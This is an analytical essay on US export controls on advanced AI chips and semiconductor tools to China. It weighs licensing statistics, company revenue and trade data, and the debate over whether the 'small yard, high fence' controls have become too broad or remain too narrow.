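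Approval rates depend on whether they count applications that BIS returns without action, often because something is missing. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that BIS had denied only 8 percent of applications to supply listed Chinese companies. CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices Part 2* points out that counting returned applications lowers China's overall approval rate by 20 percentage points.

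BIS handled 3,934 applications involving listed Chinese companies from 2018 to 2023. It denied, revoked or returned 33 percent of them, but these accounted for $545 billion of the $880 billion requested, or 62 percent. BIS was evidently harder on large requests than on small ones.

Neither rate shows how sensitive the goods were. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in its *BIS Statement to Accompany HFAC Data Disclosure* (2023) that licenses for listed companies mostly covered low-technology items, many of them "EAR99", its label for goods with no specific entry on the control list. A high approval rate may therefore mean that the license requirement covers many harmless goods, rather than that BIS is careless with dangerous ones.

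The second Trump administration has treated such approvals as a scandal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* contrasts more than 2,100 licenses for listed companies under Biden, most of them for SMIC and Huawei, with 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. The report omits that officials approved many of the SMIC and Huawei licenses under policies set by the first Trump administration. If the bureau now approves almost nothing for listed companies, the controls have also tightened on touchscreen sensors and office furniture, which it used to approve for Huawei.

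Worldwide totals of export license applications are a poor measure of the controls on AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed 37,943 applications in fiscal year 2023, according to its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2023*, and about half concerned military equipment, firearms or spacecraft that the State Department used to regulate. By 2025 the total had dropped to about 30,500. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reports a survey in which 31 companies complained of months-long delays. A backlog reduces the number of applications BIS processes without reducing the number of sales that need a license.

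A 2025 law requires BIS to report to Congress the applicant, recipient, item, value and outcome of each license application to supply listed companies in arms-embargoed countries. The reports are exempt from public disclosure, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025).

### Matching the control list to customs codes

Deseatnicov and colleagues tried to measure coverage by product. Customs officials and BIS classify goods differently, so the economists first had to work out which of about 9,400 ten-digit customs codes contained items on the control list. They matched the two lists in six ways. Two experts paired the entries by hand for one version, and another version used a table from the German export control agency. For others, the economists used language models to turn each description into a list of numbers and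 paired the descriptions with the most similar numbers.

Depending on the version, the matched codes accounted for between 22 and 40 percent of American exports to China from 2017 to 2021. Even the lowest figure is above the 18.1 percent of exports that carried a control-list code in 2020. Customs codes are broad, and one code for processors can include both controlled and ordinary chips. The method therefore gives a generous upper limit on the goods the list might cover.

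The economists then tested whether the controls had reduced trade. For each month, they compared exports of matched products to China with exports of the same products to other countries, allowing for differences in each country's overall demand and for China's tariffs. Five of the six versions of this test showed no significant effect, and in the sixth, exports of the matched products to China were slightly higher. Results varied by industry: exports of controlled transport equipment were lower, while those of controlled machinery were higher. The economists concluded that the pattern fitted "small yard, high fence".

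The test does not support so strong a conclusion. The matched codes hardly changed during the period, so the economists were mostly comparing different kinds of goods rather than the same goods before and after a control. If China buys more electronics than other countries do, that could hide sales lost to the controls. Their data also end in December 2021, ten months before the AI chip controls began.

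### What Nvidia and the toolmakers still sell

Company accounts include foreign-made goods, which makes them more useful for chips. Nvidia's annual reports give these figures for China, including Hong Kong:

| Nvidia's fiscal year | Revenue from China | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| To January 2022 | $7.1 billion | 26% |
| To January 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21% |
| To January 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17% |
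| To January 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% |

Nvidia's sales to China more than doubled after the controls began, while their share of its revenue halved. The same record could therefore support an official's claim that ordinary business continued or Nvidia's claim that it lost a market. If China had still provided 26 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the last of these years, it would have bought about $34 billion from the company, twice the actual amount. The $17 billion difference is a rough estimate of the sales that the controls prevented. It is probably too high, because American cloud companies were increasing their spending very quickly and would have reduced China's share anyway.

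These totals also include gaming chips and count customers by billing address. They end before the H20 letter, after which Nvidia's AI chip sales to China mostly stopped.

US exports of semiconductors and their components to China fell in 2023 to their lowest level since 2016, according to official trade data reported by Ji (2024) in the *South China Morning Post*. China's slow economy contributed to the fall, so the controls don't explain all of it.

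Makers of chipmaking tools came closest to estimating what share of their business the controls restricted. In the weeks after the October 2022 rules, the three largest American toolmakers told investors how much revenue they expected to lose over the following year.

| Company | China sales, fiscal 2022 | Expected loss | Loss as a share of China sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $7.3 billion | Up to $2.5 billion | Up to 34% |
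| Lam Research | $5.4 billion | $2.0–2.5 billion | 37–46% |
| KLA | $2.7 billion | $0.6–0.9 billion | 23–34% |

By these forecasts, the rules restricted between a quarter and a half of the companies' Chinese business and left the rest free. Then Chinese factories bought so many unrestricted tools that sales rose:

| China's share of revenue | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
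|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | 28% | 27% | 37% | 30% |
| Lam Research | 31% | 26% | 42% | 34% |
| KLA | 29% | 27% | 43% | 33% |

China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 36 percent in 2024. These figures include spare parts and services, and they count sales to Korean-owned factories in China as well as Chinese-owned ones.

The boom shows that most ordinary chipmaking was still open to American and Dutch suppliers. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) also lists materials, research, open-source technology and staff training among the parts of the chip supply chain that remained open to China. But some of the boom was probably stockpiling by factories that expected tighter rules, which would mean the controls were influencing purchases they didn't yet cover.

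The toolmakers also provide the best estimate of the Affiliates Rule's cost. In October 2025, Applied Materials predicted that the rule would cost it about $600 million in the next fiscal year, equal to 7 percent of its recent China sales.

### Counting codes, pages and names

BIS created four new ECCNs in its October 2022 rule: 3A090 for chips, 4A090 for computers, 4D090 for related software and 3B090 for chipmaking tools. It added eight more for tools, software and technology in December 2024, and 4E091 for model weights a month later. The total was 13, not counting codes for quantum computers and other technologies that BIS controlled separately. BIS has since removed two, leaving 11 on a list of several hundred.

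The count of eleven codes doesn't show whether the controls are narrow, because codes vary too much in size. In October 2023, BIS abolished 3B090 and moved its contents into older entries, which reduced the number of codes by one. On the same day, BIS was, in Kendler's words, "substantially expanding" its list of chipmaking tools. It also cut by two thirds the lowest score that could put a chip under 3A090, without creating a new code.

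Page counts, by contrast, overstate how much the controls have grown. The October 2022 rule took up about 30 pages of the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, and the two chip rules of October 2023 took up about 90, but the controls didn't triple in reach. Much of the added text answers public comments, works through examples or sets out exceptions, which reduce what a rule covers. The AI Diffusion Rule added about 40 pages that BIS never enforced.

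The number of rules is also a poor measure of how much the controls cover. BIS's 2025 annual report lists 13 regulatory actions between Trump's inauguration that January and the end of September. Two relaxed controls, on firearms and on Syria, one announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, one corrected an earlier rule, and three were guidance. The list omits the H20 letter and the letters BIS sent in May to makers of chip-design software, requiring licenses for sales to China. It withdrew the software letters in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American firms. A count of published rules therefore leaves out about six weeks of controls on software that almost every chip designer uses.

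Entity List totals include entries added because of other conflicts. Of the 465 entries that BIS added in fiscal year 2023, 296 were for supporting Russia's military or defense industry.

### Small compared with what?

Most of the disagreement between these measures comes from what one divides by.

| Compared with | What the controls cover | Size of the yard |
|---|---|---|
| All US goods exports to China | 0.7% licensed in 2022 | Small, though the figure leaves out refused, abandoned and foreign-made sales |
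| US toolmakers' sales to China | A quarter to a half, by their own 2022 forecasts | Large |
| New data-center AI chips | Nearly all | Large |

The trade figures support Sullivan's promise at Brookings that ordinary trade would continue. Even if BIS had banned every US chip export to China in 2022, 94 percent of US goods exports there would have continued.

Trade figures can't show whether the controls affect only a "narrow slice of technology", because a technology can make up little of trade and still matter to a whole industry. Soybean exports, for example, raise total trade and so lower the licensed share, but AI chips remain just as important to a Chinese cloud company. The toolmakers' forecasts and the chip thresholds are better evidence of how much technology the controls cover. They suggest that the controls are narrow across the economy but broad within advanced computing.

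## The arguments over whether the controls have become too broad

People on both sides generally accept that the controls cover most of advanced computing. They disagree about whether security requires controls this broad, and some critics think the controls still cover too little.

Triolo has made one of the fullest cases for narrowing the controls. He advises companies on China as a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, so some of his readers are also his clients. Defenders of the controls have nonetheless answered his arguments in detail.

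### What counts as "advanced"

Triolo complains that BIS never tied the word "advanced" to what the industry's leaders were making. In October 2022 it set the limit for factories that make logic chips at 16/14 nanometers, when leading manufacturers were already making 7- and 5-nanometer chips. BIS hasn't moved that limit since, so it covers more ordinary technology each year, and American toolmakers lose sales that in his view have little to do with security.

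He would set the factory limit at 3 or 2 nanometers. For chips, he suggests Nvidia's Rubin generation, due in late 2026, or Feynman, due in 2028. A standing panel of technical advisers would help BIS review the limits regularly. If BIS drew the line at Rubin, Nvidia could sell China the B200, which is far above the current thresholds.

The best reply is that the limit should depend on what a technology can do, however old it is. TSMC made Nvidia's V100 on a 12-nanometer process, a refinement of its 16-nanometer one, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s in 2020. A factory at BIS's limit can therefore make chips good enough to train a large language model, even if the industry doesn't consider its process advanced.

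This reply works better for factories than for chips. The V100 is below the thresholds in 3A090, so BIS lets companies sell it to China while blocking China from buying the tools to make a similar chip. That can still make sense, because a factory can make chips for years and improve its process. SMIC began 14-nanometer production in 2019 and was selling 7-nanometer chips by 2022.

The reply also holds only if someone would put the chips to a dangerous use. Triolo says there is no evidence that any military has gained a decisive new capability from advanced generative AI, and he notes that China's leading AI developers are private companies with mostly civilian customers. But FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that China's armed forces had tried to buy advanced Nvidia chips before and after the controls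 began. The intended users included units that develop nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks and design war games. In June 2026, the US government also restricted Fable and Mythos because it considered them dangerous in foreign hands.

None of this shows that AI has already given an army a decisive advantage. But if BIS had to wait for that proof, it could act only after the harm was done. Triolo's argument is more persuasive against particular limits than against acting early in general.

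One of his own observations also supports stricter limits. He says Chinese companies can get good enough results by using a larger number of weaker chips. If so, controlling only the best chips would achieve little.

His argument is weaker when he includes wind turbines, batteries and medicines in the expanded yard. Officials may have called those industries important to national security, but the AI and chip rules don't restrict them.

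### Whether each expansion closed a workaround

Sullivan was still defending the "small yard" slogan two years after the first controls. "The yard is small, and we're not looking to expand it needlessly," he said in October 2024, according to Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024). BIS had already expanded the controls by lowering its chip thresholds, so his defense depends on whether that expansion was needed.

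Gregory Allen, an AI policy specialist at CSIS, thinks the additions were necessary. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, which he co-wrote, presents the October 2023 rules as a response to Nvidia's slightly weaker chips for China. In ChinaTalk's *Biden’s Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, he says Chinese customers and their suppliers have an "infinite capacity to find legal loopholes". On this view, BIS has to keep writing rules for the original policy to work.

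The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, draws the opposite lesson from the same events. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) supports a narrow strategy but argues that the Biden administration abandoned it by continually covering more chips and adding measures against evasion.

One way to judge between these arguments is to ask whether buyers were using the newly controlled item in place of one that BIS already controlled. With the A800 they clearly were, since it was an A100 with slower connections. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a harder case. A Chinese designer that bought HBM from South Korea for its own AI chip was building a replacement for chips it could no longer import, though it wasn't disguising a forbidden purchase. BIS was controlling a new item to pursue the same target.

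The need to stop workarounds can't justify the controls on NAND storage memory, because BIS restricted advanced NAND factories in the original October 2022 rule, before there was a rule to work around. NAND stores data in phones and laptops as well as in data centers. It doesn't do an AI chip's calculations or supply the fast working memory beside it.

BIS also put China's main NAND maker, YMTC, on the Entity List. Triolo says the most plausible reason was that YMTC might supply memory for products such as smartphones to Huawei, which is also on the list. He calls this reasoning almost circular, since nobody had identified those phones as a threat. YMTC is suing to obtain BIS's documents about the decision.

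It isn't clear that the NAND controls worked. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (Allen, November 2024) says that earlier US controls had "meaningfully reversed progress" in Chinese NAND, though Allen was unsure the setback would last. The Wire China (2025) says that sanctions and export controls failed to contain YMTC, a Chinese NAND maker that is now heading for a record stock market listing. Both could be right if YMTC lost ground and then recovered.

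Triolo thinks the memory controls helped China make logic chips. Memory is easier to manufacture and doesn't need the most advanced lithography, so memory factories under the controls gave Chinese toolmakers a place to test and improve their machines. The toolmakers could then use what they had learned to make tools for logic chips. He also blames the controls for worsening a memory shortage caused by the construction of AI data centers. To let Samsung and SK Hynix expand their Chinese plants, BIS would have to license tools well beyond the limits it applies to Chinese companies.

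He would therefore lift all the memory controls. That goes too far if the aim is to limit China's AI chips, because Chinese companies can't make enough HBM. This shortage is a reason to keep the controls on HBM and probably on the DRAM factories that could supply it, but not those on NAND.

Some defenders argue that better enforcement would keep the controls from becoming broader. The Asia Society published both Triolo's essay and a reply to it, *America's Technology Siege Is Working*. The reply cites an indictment in a $2.5 billion case involving servers from the American company Supermicro, and says that relabeling shipments in a rented warehouse can be enough to get around the current system of paper declarations. It argues that if chips could verify that they were still in Abu Dhabi or Singapore, Washington would have a stronger case for relaxing license requirements there.

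The November 2026 rule gives this argument some support, since BIS added Singapore and four other countries out of fear of diversion. But BIS wouldn't have to drop any license requirement if tracking improved, and officials might prefer to keep both.

### Security, markets and bargaining

Triolo also argues that the controls have become "a broader instrument of geopolitical and industrial strategy". Supporters of the controls provide some of the best evidence for this.

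The Asia Society reply opposes H200 sales partly because they would help Chinese companies compete with American ones in markets from the Gulf to Latin America. It wants to keep the controls "long enough for American compute, software, and APIs to embed in global markets". That is a commercial aim, though the reply treats commercial leadership and security as closely connected. Sullivan separates the two more firmly in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), where he says the United States wasn't trying to deprive China of commercial technologies and still allowed it to buy many kinds of chips for games and electronics.

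His account also shows that the purpose was broad from the start. He says that even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, officials believed that AI would transform "basically everything" and that computing power was central to leading in it. They wanted to lead particularly for national security, but a lead in computing helps in almost every use of AI. Critics who say that a purely military policy later became an economic one overstate how narrow it was in 2022.

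US officials also had a real military concern. In August 2022, China held large exercises around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited the island. That month, US officials privately told Nvidia that it would need licenses to export its A100 and H100 chips. A former official told The Wire China for *Walling Off China* (2025) that the exercises "clarified" the need to act quickly, though the controls weren't a direct response to them.

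Even slowing China's chip industry, as BIS set out to do in December 2024, can serve a military aim. Collecting revenue from chip sales is much harder to explain as a military measure, because a payment to the US Treasury doesn't make a chip any less useful to the Chinese military.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a different standard when the administration reopened H20 sales in July 2025. He said the United States wouldn't sell China its best, second-best or third-best chips, but that "fourth best" was acceptable, according to Axios' *White House loosens export control grip* (2025). This standard shifts with Nvidia's product range and sets no fixed limit on chip performance.

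Lawmakers from both parties objected to the revenue-sharing plan that followed. Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, warned that the plan could give the government an incentive to license technology that would improve China's AI (Fortune, 2025). The administration had also eased controls on chip-design software and airplane parts to get China to release more rare-earth magnets.

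The new purposes didn't always lead to broader controls. In CNAS's *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024), Geoffrey Gertz wrote that Trump's team would probably use Biden's tools "at full force". Trump threatened sweeping software controls and allowed the Affiliates Rule, but he later dropped the threat and suspended the rule. He also allowed chip sales that Biden had blocked. Once officials could use the controls to raise money or win concessions, they had more reasons both to impose them and to relax them.

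### What the controls cost American companies

Triolo cites two studies to show that broad controls damage the companies they are meant to protect. The stronger is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It identifies American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put on the Entity List or two related lists, and compares these suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry.

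The stock market part of the study covers 250 cases between 2010 and 2022 in which BIS listed a customer of one of 156 suppliers. From 10 days before the announcement to 20 days after it, the suppliers' shares fell by 2.5 percent more than movements in the wider market would explain. This cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, or $130 billion for all of them together.

The suppliers also lost revenue, profits and jobs, and banks lent to them on tighter terms. Over the next three years, they didn't find enough new customers in the United States or friendly countries to replace those they had lost in China. Foreign companies that supplied the listed Chinese firms earned more.

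In practice, the controls stopped more business than the rules required. After BIS listed a company, its suppliers ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers than comparable exporters did, and they began 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones. The suppliers may have feared that those customers would resell goods to the listed company, or that BIS would list the customers next.

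But the $130 billion doesn't measure the cost of the AI controls, because most of the listings came before October 2022 and many had nothing to do with AI. The figure is also a fall in share value, not an annual loss of sales. The economists found no significant drop in the suppliers' capital spending, which would have been a sign of lasting damage. They didn't estimate the value of the security gained, and they cite theoretical work in which a country can benefit from controls that hurt its own companies.

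Three of the four researchers, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, later studied American mutual funds that owned shares in such suppliers. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* found that these funds had lower returns and greater volatility. Investors therefore also bear the cost, though this doesn't change the estimate for the suppliers.

The other study Triolo cites, *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* by Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich (CSIS, November 2024), is about chipmaking tools. They interviewed companies and collected public figures on sales and market shares. They describe "design-out", in which Chinese factories replace American tools with tools from China or other countries. They found this happening in deposition (adding thin layers to a wafer), etching, process control and testing.

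Chinese companies' share of China's chipmaking tool market reportedly rose from 21 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2023. From January to August 2023, Chinese toolmakers won 47 percent of the equipment contracts that Chinese foundries put out to tender. Some companies said that officials had told factories to buy most of their tools from a list of approved Chinese suppliers. One interviewee described a Japanese toolmaker that was removing American parts and advertising its machines as outside US export rules.

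Two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, paid for the study. Their funding doesn't make the figures wrong, but several of the claims come from companies that would gain from looser controls, including the claim that their growing sales in China would have grown faster without the controls.

Allen reached nearly the opposite conclusion that same month in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, which had funding from the RAND Corporation. He put Chinese toolmakers' share of equipment purchases in China in 2023 at only 9.6 percent by value, and cited another estimate of 15 percent. These figures differ from the 40 percent figure partly because they define the share differently. Allen counted the value of all equipment bought by chipmakers operating in China, including foreign ones, while a count of tools or contracts gives more weight to cheap Chinese machines.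 His measure is better for judging how much revenue American companies have lost so far, but the tender results may show sooner where the market is going.

The two studies also disagree about the cause. Allen points to a Chinese roadmap from September 2015, more than two years before the United States cut off the telecommunications company ZTE in the first major case of this kind. The roadmap called for China to produce 30 percent of its 20- to 14-nanometer equipment by 2025 and its own EUV machines by 2030. Allen also notes that China came to dominate solar manufacturing equipment without pressure from US export controls.

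But Allen agrees that the controls made China more determined. He reports that in 2019, when no significant US controls applied to YMTC, the company and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people to removing American technology from its supply chain because controls might come later. This supports Triolo's point that broad or unpredictable rules can drive away customers they don't yet cover. Allen answers that China can want to replace American tools without being able to, and that the 2022 rules made replacing them harder by cutting off American parts and advice.

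He compares the situation to selling China nuclear submarines, which nobody would defend by citing the revenue for American shipyards. The comparison shows that revenue alone can't justify a sale, but it isn't very useful for judging sales of chipmaking tools, which mostly make chips for cars, appliances and phones.

Critics fear that lost revenue will eventually reduce research. In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher tested this by comparing research and development spending at 30 large chip companies in the two years before and after the October 2022 controls. Spending rose by 68 percent at the affected companies and by 27 percent at the others. Schumacher doesn't conclude that the controls helped, because the affected companies were the ones selling to AI data centers and so benefited most from the AI boom, and governments were also offering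 the industry subsidies.

Much larger cost estimates assume much broader restrictions. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models a complete loss of the Chinese market for American chip companies and estimates that this would eliminate almost 500,000 jobs in the wider economy alone. ITIF is warning about where the controls might lead, not estimating their effects so far.

On this evidence, broad controls have cost American suppliers money and sent some business to competitors, but they haven't yet visibly reduced research at the leading chip companies. The boom in AI spending could be hiding damage that will appear when spending slows.

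### China's rare-earth controls

The most harmful effect of the controls may have been China's response. On 4 April 2025, China began requiring licenses to export seven rare-earth elements and magnets made from them. It expanded the requirements on 9 October, then suspended the expansion as part of the truce. According to Triolo, all US missile guidance systems contain rare-earth magnets, China is unlikely ever to license them for American weapons, and replacing the supply will take years and hundreds of billions of dollars.

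He blames the breadth of the US controls. He says China had been preparing a licensing system since 2022 and copied features of the American one, such as its rules on end uses and on goods made in other countries.

Jake Sullivan says the "small yard" was meant to prevent escalation. In *Jake Sullivan*, Schneider's interview with him for the ChinaTalk podcast, he says officials considered the risk of retaliation before October 2022 and designed the controls to avoid a "massive counterreaction". He told The Wire China that a small yard signaled restraint because it showed that the United States could do more and had chosen not to. China responded by restricting germanium and gallium, two metals used in electronics, which he calls "quite manageable". He blames the later escalation on Trump's 145 percent tariffs.

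China's responses became harsher while Biden was still in office. After the December 2024 chip rules, it quickly imposed new controls on critical minerals for American military users, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes*. But these controls were much less severe than a licensing system that could stop production at car factories.

The dates suggest that China's two 2025 measures had different causes. China announced the April licensing two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs on most of the world, so tariffs are the most likely trigger, although the 145 percent rate that Sullivan mentions came about a week later. The October extension came ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, which fits Triolo's explanation much better. But China was then responding to a rule that covered thousands of companies and goods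 of every kind, rather than to the AI chip thresholds.

Triolo also quotes a senior Chinese trade official as saying in October 2025 that China couldn't have its rare earths "coming back to us in missile guidance systems". He thinks Beijing is arguably trying to target military users more precisely than Washington does. That view is generous, because China's controls also disrupted civilian carmakers. But Washington can't easily reject the official's reasoning, since it closely resembles the original American case for restricting chips.

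Sullivan admits that his administration did too little to reduce US dependence on Chinese rare earths. That weakens his defense, because a strategy that relied on Chinese restraint needed a plan in case that restraint ended.

### Whether the controls have held back Chinese AI

Triolo asks what the controls have slowed and what the United States has gained. Chinese developers keep releasing better models, and they have learned to do more with less computing through methods such as using only part of a model to process each word and calculating at lower precision. The Asia Society reply accepts much of this, saying that DeepSeek's R1 rivaled leading American models at a fraction of the training cost and that Chinese open models account for nearly 30 percent of the world's use of open models.

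But it distinguishes building a model from running one for many users. After the Chinese developer Zhipu released its GLM-4.7 model in December 2025, demand overwhelmed its servers, and it capped daily new subscriptions to its coding service at 20 percent of the earlier number. DeepSeek's service has repeatedly slowed or failed. Chinese executives say computing power is the main limit on their ability to compete abroad.

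American companies accounted for 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, with Nvidia alone accounting for 67 percent, according to Stanford University figures reproduced by American Action Forum. These shares appear to be by chip designer, not owner, and so to include Nvidia chips in China. The figures show how much Chinese developers still depend on American designs, but do not measure how much computing capacity those developers have.

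The shortages alone don't prove that the controls caused them. Popular AI services in the United States have also limited their users when demand rose suddenly, and in 2026 China's government blocked hundreds of thousands of H200 chips that Washington had approved. Tencent's statement in November 2026 is better evidence, because the company linked a probable delay in training its next models to a specific US rule.

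The controls have probably made Chinese AI services scarcer and more expensive to run, and they may have delayed some models, but they haven't stopped Chinese companies from building good ones. The American Action Forum compares this to the Cold War, when Western controls run through CoCom delayed the Soviet bloc's access to technology without preventing it.

The benefit of a delay depends on what is delayed and for how long. If Zhipu turns away programmers for a few months, that helps its American competitors but doesn't obviously make anyone safer. The security benefit could be large if China's armed forces have to wait two years for an important capability. Nearly all the public evidence concerns commercial services, while the stated reason for the controls is mostly military.

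### The case that the controls are too narrow

Another group of critics agrees with Triolo that BIS uses the word "advanced" badly, but thinks the word covers too little. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, by the House Select Committee on the CCP, finds that the country-wide controls keep only the most advanced chipmaking tools out of China. Toolmakers have kept selling China "vast quantities" of other very capable machines. The committee also finds that strict limits on individual companies have some effect, but that Chinese buyers get around them by hiding who they are.

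In their American Enterprise Institute report on lithography, Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres propose controlling each machine by measurable features, such as the wavelength of its light and how accurately it lines up one layer with the next, instead of relying on what buyers say they plan to make. BIS would presume denial of license applications for machines above the limits anywhere in China, whoever the buyer was. Controls on important components would come later, so that Chinese companies couldn't import a machine in pieces.

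This would keep buyers from getting around the limits by understating their plans, but it would also make the controls much broader, because factories that make only ordinary chips use the same machines. The institute accepts that its plan would cause friction with the Netherlands and probably lead China to retaliate.

One of its examples also shows how difficult the plan would be to carry out. It reports that SMIC has been testing a Chinese-made immersion machine, designed for 28-nanometer chips, to make 7-nanometer and possibly 5-nanometer ones. Washington could still restrict foreign parts for the machine, but a ban on Dutch machines wouldn't stop SMIC from using it.

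Allen's CSIS paper gives a more general reason for stricter controls. When controls apply only to goods shipped from the United States, American companies can move production abroad. In 2016, the three largest American toolmakers' sales to China were about 1.1 times the value of all such tools exported from the United States to China. By 2024 the ratio had risen to 3.1, because the companies were supplying much more from factories in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. Allen concludes that partial controls have most of the drawbacks of strict ones, including lost American jobs and a stronger Chinese effort to replace American tools, but few of the benefits.

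China's reaction depends on how far the controls go, which weakens his argument. He is probably right that no change in US policy would persuade China to stop trying to make its own tools. But China can pursue that goal at different speeds, and it can retaliate more or less severely, as it did in 2025.

FDD is more concerned with enforcement. It wants the Commerce Department to revoke Chinese companies' access to chips they bought unlawfully, and Congress to investigate how many chips they obtained while the headquarters test was in doubt. It notes that China's armed forces kept buying Nvidia chips even as they used more of Huawei's, which suggests that Chinese chips still couldn't meet their needs.

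Those purchases are evidence of continuing military demand, but the chips were already on the control list, so the purchases don't show that the list is too short. They support better enforcement more clearly than new restrictions on factories that make ordinary chips.

### How large a lead, and for what

Better data could settle some of these disputes. Researchers could agree on a way to measure Chinese toolmakers' market share, and more procurement records could show what the Chinese military does with AI chips. But people who want the controls for different reasons would still disagree about how broad they should be.

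Views on whether the controls are too broad depend largely on where people think AI is heading. Some supporters of strict controls expect the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to gain a decisive military advantage. Triolo describes this as a theoretical advantage five to ten years away. Anyone who takes the prospect seriously has reason to deny China almost any large supply of computing power, because even a short delay could decide the outcome. On this view, even controls that broad would be too narrow if they left China a way to build superintelligence.

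Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that if there is no clear path to superintelligence, strict controls may fail while needlessly shutting American companies out of the world's largest chip market. By the same reasoning, the case for strict controls grows stronger as AI systems become more capable, and they have become much more capable since the December 2025 H200 decision that Brookings was defending.

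People who mainly want to keep American weapons ahead would have more reason to watch military buyers and less reason to restrict the computing that runs shopping sites or coding assistants. Those who want American companies to lead the world market disagree about selling chips to Chinese competitors. The Asia Society reply argues for denying them the chips, while David Sacks and Jensen Huang would sell them older ones to keep them dependent on American technology.

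Sullivan and Triolo disagree about whether the H200 should be controlled, though not about how fast it is. Triolo no longer considers it an advanced chip because it is a full generation and more than 18 months behind the best. Sullivan told The Wire China that it belongs inside the yard of restricted technologies because China's biggest problem in AI is a shortage of computing power, which large numbers of H200s would help to solve. He said the aim had never been to stay just one generation ahead.
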